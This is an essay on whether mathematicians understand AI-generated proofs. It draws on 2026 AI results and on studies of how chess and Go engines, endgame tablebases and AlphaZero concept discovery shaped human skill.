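In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, the mathematician Weinreich (2026) doubts whether this work counts as understanding, because AI helped with so much of it. He calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics and says that Tao's digestion is itself a report of AI-generated thoughts. He compares mathematicians in this position to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but understands nothing. Weinreich also holds that people understand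 best what they have written themselves.

This account overstates what Tao disclosed. He wrote that he had used a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and to confirm several calculations. The comparison with chess also fails where understanding is concerned, because the novice couldn't say why any move was good, whereas a reader of Tao's post can find new colliding points by hand. The source of an explanation doesn't determine whether a person has understood it. But Weinreich's worry applies more strongly to the tens of sequel papers that he says appeared within a week, many of them written in large part by AI, because such a paper may extend the result without anyone having learned much.

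### Results with no three-line formula

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which was about 80 years old. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Erdős had a good arrangement based on a square grid. The number 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 is a sum of two squares in four ways: 33² + 4², 32² + 9², 31² + 12² and 24² + 23². Allowing for signs and order, a point well inside a large grid has 32 others at distance √1105. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 16 unit distances per point. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give more unit distances per point, but this number grows extremely slowly as the grid gets larger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of unit distances among n points stays below n to the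 power 1 + ε once n is large.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the disproof as a construction from algebraic number theory. The grid points are Gaussian integers, and the AI's construction uses number fields, the broader family of number systems that Gaussian integers come from. It also needs an argument by Golod and Shafarevich, who showed in the 1960s that certain infinite towers of number fields exist. A number theorist can therefore approach the construction as an extension of Erdős's own, but checking it takes a specialist because there is no single picture of points to measure. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the result came from a general-purpose model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems.

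Alpöge and an internal version of Claude also solved a famous problem in geometry with a 108-page manuscript constructing six-dimensional spaces, shaped like a sphere, on which complex coordinates fit together smoothly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that a mathematician named Engel then wrote a self-contained exposition and that B. Alexeev formalized the proof in Lean. So a person was able to explain a long, technical AI argument, even though the result had no formula for amateurs to experiment with.

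In October the same thing happened faster in computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the widely used assumption that every method takes exponential time, meaning at least 2 to the power δn steps for some fixed δ above zero. On 26 October OpenAI released an algorithm, found by its AI, that takes less than exponential time. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and lost that support at once, so computer scientists had a strong reason to find out how the algorithm worked.

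### How referees graded AI solutions

Famous results attract readers who will put up with bad writing, so the First Proof project gives a better idea of what an ordinary AI proof is like to read. Mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but not published, AI systems attempt them, and experts referee the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) covers ten problems and four systems. Two or three referees examined each of the 39 solutions.

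The strongest results were mixed. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that coordinates several calls to AI models and costs about $350 per problem. Referees judged its answers to six of the ten problems correct, needing at most minor revisions. Single queries to GPT-5.5-Pro, which cost about $12 each, solved four of the nine problems analysed.

The referees' complaints about exposition bear more directly on understanding. They repeatedly found that the AI solutions spelled out routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions gave "standard arguments" as the reason for a crucial step, and others cited papers that did not contain the result. A reader of such a proof has to reconstruct the main idea herself. On three of the problems, however, AI systems found arguments that differed from the human solutions, so readers sometimes had something new to learn.

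Referees scored the third batch, released on 14 October, separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems for correctness but received full marks for exposition on only four. GPT-6 Astra passed seven, and the other three systems passed four, three and none. A blank solution scored zero, but an incorrect one could score below zero because someone has to spend time reading it. Weinreich objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded the project, with some of the money going to research grants for referees. The funding is a fair reason to be cautious about the pass rates, but it would hardly explain why the referees criticized the writing so heavily.

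ProofCouncil's developers also tried it on open problems, and it solved one posed by a mathematician on the team. The team gave the answer to three outside experts, who thought the results were new and the argument was probably correct. The mathematician and the three experts have since verified most of the proof while preparing a further publication. Conditions were about as favourable as they get, since the person who asked the question wanted the answer and knew whom to consult, but checking most of the proof still took four people.

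### 372 results in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 problems, which came from about 4,000 attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

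People could not keep up with the AI's solutions. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses. Henry Wilton cared about more than a dozen of the problems and found the write-ups varied wildly in quality. He expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months. Some manuscripts are at least 170 pages long.

The broadest early survey, Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), covered about a tenth of the release. Xie had an AI system go through the papers on 38 of the problems, pick out up to three devices in each proof and search for earlier versions of them. A later review corrected theorem statements and checked selected arguments, but it did not certify the proofs. Xie presents the resulting entries as starting points for specialists. One entry concerns a lemma from a paper on Boolean circuits, which compute with AND and OR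 gates. The lemma had given a lower bound on the size of circuits three layers deep, and Xie reports having already used it to get a bound for circuits of any fixed depth.

Follow-up work has concentrated on the quasi-Riemann theorem, which shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI's proof is 199 pages long. Before the end of October, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered the 7/8 by varying the proof's parameters, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex helping to search for better bounds. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) refined the method again. Changing the proof in this way required identifying which parts could be altered, which a person or an AI could have done.

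Other mathematicians used the theorem without reading the proof. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) takes the theorem as a hypothesis to improve the previous estimate of 0.2. The paper states that it was written without examining the proof or the formalization. Nothing is wrong with this, but it means that citations of an AI theorem are poor evidence that anyone has understood it.

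Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, came closest to digesting OpenAI's proof, setting out to write a shorter and more readable one. Ji's proof replaces OpenAI's number system, built from the square root of −3, with the Gaussian integers. It also quotes a published theorem on how many zeros a family of functions can have, where the original derived such estimates itself, and it treats one function instead of a whole family. The resulting theorem is much weaker, ruling out zeros only beyond 599/600, but that trade-off may be worthwhile for a reader who wants to learn the method. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November made all these bounds obsolete as facts about primes, so any value they still have is in their methods.

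There is good evidence for only a handful of the 372 results that people have understood the argument well enough to rework it, and AI assisted with much of that work. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expresses no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all the papers, they could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on understanding major AI results.

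### Which results are easiest to absorb

Two months before the October release, the mathematician Timothy Gowers had noticed that most of the famous problems solved by AI were settled by examples or counterexamples. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) doubts that machines are especially suited to such problems as a class. Logical form doesn't even separate them from other theorems. Ivan Vinogradov's proof that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes could be described as finding an example of a number beyond which there are no exceptions. Nobody describes it that way, because the difficulty lies in making three primes add up to a given number.

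Gowers suggests that language models succeed because they know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after many failed attempts. These strengths help with some ways of finding examples, such as trying all the standard objects or combining known constructions. He thought people were still better at sensing whether an approach was getting anywhere, which he calls having a "nose", though he expected models to acquire this ability soon. Experts' reactions fitted his account. They were often amazed at first, then looked closely and decided that a specialist with the right small hint could have found the solution quite easily.

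The October release weakens the pattern he started from but supports his explanation. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples by Leech and colleagues' count, and the quasi-Riemann theorem is a general statement about all zeros. But Xie's survey repeatedly found established methods used in new settings. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that his own trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with another from ergodic theory appears in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". At least one person has a head start in understanding a proof built this way, but the people who know the methods it combines may work in different fields and may never have spoken to each other.

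Counterexamples can therefore still be hard to understand. The unit distance disproof and the 108-page construction on the six-dimensional sphere both produce examples, and both require specialist knowledge. The Jacobian counterexample was easier because it was a small object that anyone could compute with. Within a day people were changing it, plotting its behaviour and looking for related examples, and they could test each guess in minutes. A reader of a long proof may work for weeks before having anything to test.

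The comparison slightly overstates how much a result's shortness helps people understand it, because the Jacobian conjecture was also famous and had little competition for leading mathematicians' attention. The 3-SAT algorithm was harder to study than a three-line formula, but researchers still simplified its proof within days because everyone in the field needed to know about it. Most of the problems in the October release had only a few specialists each, and people like Wilton received a dozen on the same morning.

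## What engines did to the skill of chess and Go players

Machines have outplayed the best chess players since around the turn of the century, and the best Go players since 2016. Anyone with a phone can now ask a chess engine for the best move in almost any position and get a stronger answer than a world champion's. Researchers can use decades of recorded games to study how this affected human skill.

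An engine gives a move and a score, without reasons. In chess it measures the score in pawns, so +0.8 means White's advantage is worth about four-fifths of a pawn. If White's next move drops the score to −1.2, she has lost the equivalent of two pawns, which researchers count as a blunder. Go programs show several suggested moves, with the probability of winning and the likely continuation for each. A player who wants to know why her move was bad has to try it on the screen, see how the engine replies and work out the principle herself.

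Players train with engines by playing against them, preparing openings with them, and replaying their own games to find the moves where the engine's score of their position fell. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player in 2020, has described comparing a program's suggestions with other moves and using the program to predict what opponents will do early in a game.

### Early chess computers as sparring partners

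The first chess computers on sale were too weak to teach a master anything and showed only the move they had chosen, so their value was as opponents. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, measured that value by comparing Western European players with Soviet players. Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players had almost no access to them until 1989, partly because of a Western embargo on electronics. The comparison covers about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

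Before 1977, the strength of players in the two regions followed the same trend. Western players pulled ahead while only they had the machines, and the difference faded after 1989. On average, access raised a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, by about 11 points. A player rated d points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Gaining 11 points therefore raises her expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. This gain is small, but it is averaged over all players in the region, including those who never used a chess computer, so those who trained with one probably gained more.

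Western and Soviet players differed in many other ways, but several details suggest that the computers caused the gains. The gains were among players weaker than the best computer available that year, and were larger in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. Owners of early computers also usually took White themselves, because the computers varied their play too little with White. Western players' moves improved more in their games with White than with Black, although that difference could be due to chance.

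Practice against a machine differed somewhat from practice against people. Computers don't lose concentration, and players with access to them were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders.

### Better decisions or memorized openings

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Less than a year later, in February 2017, an update to Leela gave the public a Go program stronger than any professional. Tournament rules forbid players to consult programs during a match, so every professional game since then has tested the players' unaided skill.

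In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. They compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the best move found by KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The quality of human moves had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016.

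*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examines the years around Leela's release more closely, using 24,973 games by 1,241 professionals. Before the release, a typical move in the first thirty lowered a player's winning probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards, this loss shrank by 0.756 points, or 30.5%. Players at every level improved, the weakest professionals slightly more than the strongest, and players under 27 improved more than older ones.

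More practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. Choi and colleagues found no gain after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than the professionals. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in South Korea that supports the same conclusion. Go players doing military service had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

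The players' improvement does not seem to come only from memorizing the program's openings. Shin and colleagues discarded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that never occurred before, so a player can't have memorized the right reply to the whole position. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's best line improved too.

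These tests rule out only the simplest kind of copying. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or another program's first. Go players also learn sequences for a single corner of the board, which they can reuse when the rest of the board is unfamiliar.

Choi and colleagues' figures suggest that much of the gain came in the opening. Younger players improved more than older players by 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves, but by an average of only 0.050 over the first 180. These figures imply that the difference after move 30 was roughly 0.02 points per move, about a tenth of the difference in the opening. Choi and colleagues think programs help most at the start because those positions are the hardest for people to judge. But players are also most likely to have studied early positions at home, and the data can't separate these explanations.

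Even so, professionals now choose better moves in positions that no program could have shown them. If understanding is a set of abilities, as Avigad holds, this is evidence that they understand something new about Go, even if they can't put it into words.

Go players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in their database. After 2016, that move came earlier in the game than the long-term trend would predict. It had been about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves before 2016, but was only 0.09 points worse afterwards. To check whether players were copying new moves from programs, the researchers added 600,000 moves by a program to the older part of the database. The rise in novelty hardly changed, though these were only a small sample of the program moves players could have seen.

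*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a burst of change in openings in 2018 that was brief and modest by historical standards. Many standard moves had already disappeared in the middle of the twentieth century, without any influence from computer programs.

### Why chess changed more slowly

Elite chess players show no such leap. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021, played by each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors, top 20 seniors and their opponents. They left out the first ten moves of every game because elite players know them by heart, though players can prepare openings well beyond move ten.

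The best chess players improved slowly. Between the mid-1990s and 2010, the share of their moves that matched the engine's first choice rose by around 2%. Juniors improved suddenly around 1999, but strong home-computer engines and the internet were both spreading then, so engines may explain only part of the improvement. Prodigies also became grandmasters younger. Bobby Fischer earned the title at 15 and a half in 1958, which remained the record until 1991. By 2002, the record was 12 years and seven months.

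A new generation of engines built on neural networks arrived in the late 2010s and had no visible effect on the quality of elite play. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called one of them, AlphaZero, his hero and said it had made him a very different player in style. His moves in those years were among his best, but by the engine's measure they scored slightly lower than his moves in 2012 and 2013.

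The most likely reason for the contrast with Go is that chess engines became superhuman earlier and more gradually. They had overtaken the best players by the mid-2000s, so a somewhat better engine added little. In Go, the programs available before AlphaGo were rated below 2,000 when the best professionals were at about 3,800, and the programs that followed were rated well above 4,000. Go is also more complex, which probably left its experts with more to learn.

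*AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* reports that AI narrowed the gap between more and less gifted professionals of the same age in shogi, or Japanese chess. It also links the spread of AI to earlier retirement.

### Who learns from the answers

Professionals have good reason to study an engine's advice carefully, but amateurs can ignore it or enjoy it without learning anything. On Lichess, a free chess site, any player can have the engine Stockfish analyse a finished game. It scores each move and shows better ones. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, calculate that Carlsen at his peak could expect to beat this engine in about 12 of 1,000 games.

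Researchers followed 52,251 players on one site through up to 50 games each against its practice bots. Players had a 21% chance of requesting analysis after a win but only an 11% chance after a loss, when they presumably had more to learn. Stronger players were more willing to review their losses.

Analysing lost games seems at first to help players improve. Each loss a player had analysed was associated with later accuracy 0.05 points higher, and each analysed win with accuracy 0.05 points lower, on a scale where the average game scores 88. Twenty analysed losses would therefore correspond to a gain of one point, or about 0.15 standard deviations. An earlier version of the paper, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, reported that feedback on failures improves later performance.

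In the revised paper, Riedl and Bogert attribute the gain to motivation. Keen players analyse their losses, and they would have improved anyway. To separate the effect of analysis from that of motivation, Riedl and Bogert used factors that should affect whether a player gets analysis without affecting her play in any other way, such as whether she had used the feature before and how many games other people had analysed that day. After this correction, the average effect of analysis was zero.

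This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Riedl and Bogert say that motivated players are more likely to discover the feature, so having used it before is partly a sign of motivation, which they wanted to remove as a factor. Fifty games also took only 53 days on average, which is not long to improve at chess. Still, their results give good reason to doubt that access to an engine improves a player who makes no particular effort to learn from it.

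The benefits also went to different people than in the 1980s. Each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 points for stronger players and 0.021 for weaker ones. These figures include the effect of motivation, so they don't prove that the engine caused stronger players to pull ahead. In Gaessler and Piezunka's data, by contrast, weaker players caught up. The difference may be due to how the players practised. A player has to find her own moves when playing against a computer, but she can click through an analysis without thinking.

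Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues directly tested a similar difference in an experiment with 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger according to Glessmer (2026). The members trained online at home for twelve weeks. As Poulidis describes in *Research platform overview*, they played against an engine set to their own level, and the app alerted everyone at critical moments when there was a best move to find. One group could also ask the app to reveal the move. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that this group improved by 30%, while the group that received only the alerts improved by 64%.

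INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that the members who could ask for moves knew they were relying on the help too much, yet asked for it more often as the weeks passed. Telling players that easy answers hurt their learning may do little good if the answers remain easy to get. Lichess at least makes its users finish the game before they see the engine's analysis.

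Riedl and Bogert also found that players who had used more analysis chose from a narrower range of openings. To test whether analysis was the cause, they examined 42 updates to Lichess between 2020 and 2023. In the 15 days after the 24 updates that affected the analysis feature, the variety of openings on the site fell by 0.14 standard deviations. After the 18 other updates, it rose by 0.19. They identified the analysis updates by searching the release notes for the word "analysis", so the test doesn't show that players used the feature more. The loss of variety may also have been healthy, if players were dropping bad openings.

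This finding is compatible with the increase in novelty in Go, because players can abandon old openings together and then settle on the same new ones.

### How practice changed

Engines have changed players' daily habits more visibly than their results. Häggström (2026), a mathematician and Swedish national master, describes these changes in *On chess and mathematics*. Grandmasters use engines to find new opening ideas and prepare them before a game, and weaker players then copy the grandmasters. Cheating with engines has become a bigger problem, though he considers it fairly contained.

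He particularly regrets the decline of the post-mortem, the traditional conversation after a tournament game in which the two opponents talked through what each had been thinking. Post-mortems have become less popular because many players would rather look up the engine's analysis. Shin Jin-seo has likewise said that in Go, replaying and discussing a game with other players became "almost meaningless" once programs could identify the errors.

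A post-mortem is a poor way to find the best move, but it makes players explain their reasons to someone who was trying to solve the same problem. Thurston thought this kind of conversation could pass on an idea in minutes. The better scores in Go show that professionals can choose better moves even with less of it. Nobody seems to have measured whether they have become worse at explaining their moves.

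Correspondence chess has suffered most. Its players take days or weeks over a move, and nobody can stop them from consulting an engine at home, so the rules allow it. The 2022 world championship was a round robin with 17 players and 136 games. Aleksandr Dronov died during the tournament, and the organizers awarded wins to his opponents in his ten unfinished games. The other 126 games were all draws, so those ten opponents shared first place.

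Häggström thinks engines have killed correspondence chess in spirit, though tournaments continue. He says the same of centaur chess, in which a person and an engine play as a team. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares the same players in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments, and concludes that adopting AI makes people's traditional competitive abilities obsolete. Players who excelled at the board were not assured of doing well once everyone could use a machine.

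### Whether mathematics can survive in the same way

Chess as a whole is thriving, but Häggström argues that this shouldn't encourage mathematicians. People play chess because they enjoy it, and they watch grandmasters to see how a person reacts to an unexpected sacrifice. Engines play much better, but they can't replace the players because audiences want to watch people, and hardly anyone follows games between engines.

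Society pays for mathematics for a different reason, Häggström continues. Engineers, scientists and economists need it, and someone crossing a bridge wants it to stand up and doesn't care who did the mathematics. If AI produces better mathematics at a lower cost, the public has little reason to pay people to do it. Much pure mathematics has no obvious use, but he believes its funding would shrink to almost nothing if the subject as a whole weren't so useful.

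He also rejects the suggestion that governments could support mathematics as an art. Critics already object to opera subsidies because opera's audience is small, and the audience for a beautiful proof may be limited to specialists in one subfield. He doesn't expect mathematicians to keep their jobs by directing AI, teaching its results or choosing which ones belong in textbooks, either. He thinks Fernando Borretti, who considered these roles in a blog post, is probably right that AI will become better at them too.

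Häggström published this in August, before the release of 372 results in October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Both have made his assumption about what AI can do more plausible, but his conclusion about mathematicians depends on more than that assumption.

One reply is that people who use mathematics need more than correct theorems. Someone has to decide what to ask and whether the answer fits the purpose. A correct proof about the wrong equations doesn't help an engineer. This is a good argument for keeping some people who understand mathematics, but perhaps not many, and it gets weaker as AI improves at translating between practical needs and formal statements.

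Another reply is that mathematicians, as Häggström himself says, earn their living by teaching as well as by research. A university that needs lecturers won't dismiss them because a machine has proved a theorem. Their jobs depend on whether students still want to learn mathematics, and to learn it from people. Häggström expects AI to outcompete people at teaching too, but that depends on what students prefer, and the popularity of human chess shows that people don't always prefer the stronger performer.

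For expertise, the most important reply is that his argument is about money, and people can become highly skilled without earning much from it. He cites a common estimate that fewer than a hundred chess players earn a decent income from prizes and appearance fees. Several thousand others get by if they also coach and write. Yet millions play, and the best play better than their predecessors did. Mathematics could likewise lose most of its paid jobs and still have people who understand it.

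But chess is more accessible to amateurs than research mathematics is. A beginner can enjoy a game on the first afternoon, and a strong club player can follow much of what happens in a world championship. Reading a research paper in number theory usually takes years of full-time study, which scholarships and salaries now pay for. If that money disappeared, amateurs might still work on olympiad problems and elementary number theory, but nobody might learn enough to follow a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

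Unlike research mathematics, chess also has a rule against using engines in tournament games, though players can train with them. *When the Scaffold Stays On (2026)*, a study of how people acquire elite skills, points out that this ban keeps training strictly separate from evaluation. It gives players a reason to turn the engine's answers into skill of their own, and their ratings soon show whether they have succeeded.

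A mathematician may use any help in writing a paper, and the journal judges the theorem and the proof regardless of what she could have done alone. Her work is closer to correspondence chess, where players have plenty of time and may use machines. She won't face the endless draws, because mathematics doesn't run out of new problems the way a chess game runs out of winning chances. An AI's proof also gives her more to study than an engine's move and score, because it contains the steps that lead to the conclusion, even if it presents them badly. But she can publish the theorem without learning how those steps work. In mathematics, people are tested without help mainly as students in written examinations and as speakers who have to answer questions at the blackboard after a talk.

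## Trying to learn from perfect play: endgame tables and AlphaZero

Engines play chess far better than people, but they can still be wrong. For positions with only a few pieces left, players can use a tablebase, which lists the correct result and the best moves for every possible position. It contains no reasons, so players' attempts to learn from it test whether people can extract ideas from answers that are always right.

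### Working backwards from checkmate

A program builds a tablebase by starting from checkmate and working backwards. Suppose White has a king and a rook, and Black has only a king. The program lists every placement of the three pieces with either side to move, at most 2 × 64³ = 524,288 positions, and marks those in which Black is in checkmate. In one of them, White's king is on c7, White's rook is on a1 and Black's king is on a7 (the letter gives the column and the number gives the row). The rook attacks the whole a-column and White's king guards b6, b7 and b8, so Black's king has no safe square.

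If the rook is on h1 instead and it is White's turn, White can move the rook to a1, so the program labels this position a win in one.

In the next position, Black's king is on a8, the rook is still on h1 and it is Black's turn. White's king guards b7 and b8, so Black's only legal move is to a7, which leads to the position just labelled. The program therefore labels this position as lost for Black. If the rook is instead on h7 and it is White's turn, White can reach the lost position by moving the rook to h1, so this is a win in two.

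The program applies two rules repeatedly. A position with White to move is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for Black. A position with Black to move is lost only if every legal move leads to a win for White. When a pass labels no new positions, the remaining positions are draws, because a lone king can't win.

A person can see the idea in this example. The rook makes a waiting move, Black's king has to step onto a7, and the rook gives mate. The table holds only the number of moves to mate, which is two, and the moves that achieve it. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by 64, so a table for five pieces has to cover about two billion.

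### Browne and Roycroft against the tables

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built one of the first tablebases, for king and queen against king and rook. According to ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, he did it to settle a dispute with the chess master David Levy about whether such a table could be built. Players had known since the eighteenth century that the queen nearly always wins, but they thought the win was easier than it is.

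In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against Belle, Thompson's chess machine, which used the table to defend. With perfect play, Browne could win the rook or give checkmate within 31 moves of the starting position. A game is a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so he had 19 moves to spare. He conceded the draw after 45 moves, as DavidMMIX records in *Browne v Belle*.

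Browne studied the ending and tried again later that month from a different position. This time he captured the rook on move 50, the last one available. In notes on the game, DavidMMIX describes the final 16 moves as a series of zugzwangs, positions in which a player would be safe if he could pass but must make a damaging move. Two games are too few to tell how much Browne had learned, but we can see from them why he had underestimated the problem. Rubery explains in the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess* that the ending looks easy in tournaments because the defender usually doesn't know how to make it difficult.

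The ending with two bishops against a knight was harder still. Since the mid-nineteenth century, books had taught that the knight could draw from a certain defensive position. Thompson's five-piece tables showed that the bishops win, although capturing the knight can take them 66 moves. The endgame magazine EG published the discovery in 1983, and its *A Prophecy Fulfilled* presented it as evidence that computers could change endgame theory. *Can we solve chess one day* (2010) describes other endings that players had for centuries believed were drawn, but that anyone patient enough to find over 100 perfect moves can win.

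John Roycroft, EG's editor and an authority on endgames, then tried to master the two-bishop ending with the full table at hand. He worked with Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, and described the attempt in "Expert against Oracle". After long study he still could not play the ending reliably, probably because the table gave him the best move in any position but no intermediate goals. A person who has to play 66 good moves needs to know what position to aim for after, for example, the first ten.

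### Nunn's usable rules

John Nunn, a grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, had more success. In the 1990s he wrote several books of advice based on the tables. His *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* divides queen against rook into four stages. In the first, White drives Black's king towards the edge of the board. In the next three, White breaks defences with Black's rook on the fourth, third and then second row from that edge. The last stage leads to a position that François-André Philidor published in 1777, in which Black has to move the rook away from the king and soon loses it.

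Nunn thought a strong player could work out how to break the second-row defence during a game. To break the third-row defence, a player had to know the method beforehand. White has to move the queen away from a square where it appears to dominate the board. The rook then has no safe square on its row, so Black's king must move, and the queen crosses to the other side with check. A player who knows how to win from two particular positions can deal with this defence.

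Following advice of this kind often takes more moves than following the table. Analysts who write for players sometimes choose a slower win because it is more systematic and easier to remember. The extra moves did little harm in a win by the grandmaster Hannes Stefánsson that Nunn annotated. Stefánsson wasted four moves at one point and three more soon afterwards, but he still broke down each defence in turn.

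*Brute force*, a comparison of endgame tables with computer proofs in geometry, says that a table gives "no hint whatsoever of any plan or strategy". That is true of any single entry, but Nunn found plans by studying many entries and choosing which to ignore. His method is less concise but clearer, like the readable edition of the Riemann proof.

His task was easier than Roycroft's, so his success doesn't mean that Roycroft was less skilful. Queen against rook has fewer pieces and much shorter wins, and players had already named some of its important positions. Even so, the rules are hard to apply under pressure. In a 2006 game between the grandmasters Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko, the player with the queen manoeuvred for about 40 moves, came within a few moves of winning the rook, and then allowed his opponent to force stalemate.

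### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

A tablebase stores each position separately. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, and its neural network has to evaluate positions that were not in its training games. It must therefore rely on patterns that apply to many positions, which people might be able to learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find patterns that human players didn't know and teach them to grandmasters.

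The network processes a position in layers, and each of the two layers they searched produces 16,384 numbers. They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights, they used AlphaZero's search, which explores many continuations before choosing a move. They looked for weights that, at each step, scored the preferred continuation higher than the rejected ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer produces (5, 2, 7) after the preferred move and (3, 2, 9) after a rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) fit because they give scores of 5 and 3. Many other weights would also fit, so they chose those with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero. For a plan that works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the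 preferred continuation should score lower.

To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, the researchers used positions from its own games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves as best.

Most of the resulting concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them by trying to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

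The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted the main patterns from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct it more accurately than the human patterns could, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every thousand candidates passed both filters.

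A concept that passes is unusual compared with the human games in the sample, but a grandmaster may already have thought of it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since a complex chess idea usually resembles several known ones.

### What the grandmasters learned

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no verbal explanation and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

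All four improved. One went from 0 to 5 out of 12, another from 4 to 7, and another from 3 to 5. The fourth solved 6 of 16 before the lesson and 7 of 15 afterwards. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much such an average varies by chance) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Gains and losses come in whole puzzles, so if eight of the 13 concepts showed gains, two showed losses and the average was 0.85, the standard error must be at least about 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice 0.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

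More seriously, the study had no human control group. The researchers compared the machine student with a copy trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games and then took the same final test. The players may have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think it is less likely with elite players because they already look for surprising moves. They call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

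One puzzle shows more clearly what there was to learn. A grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This drew the pawn forward to h6 and weakened the cover around Black's king. In one line, White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn isn't on h6.

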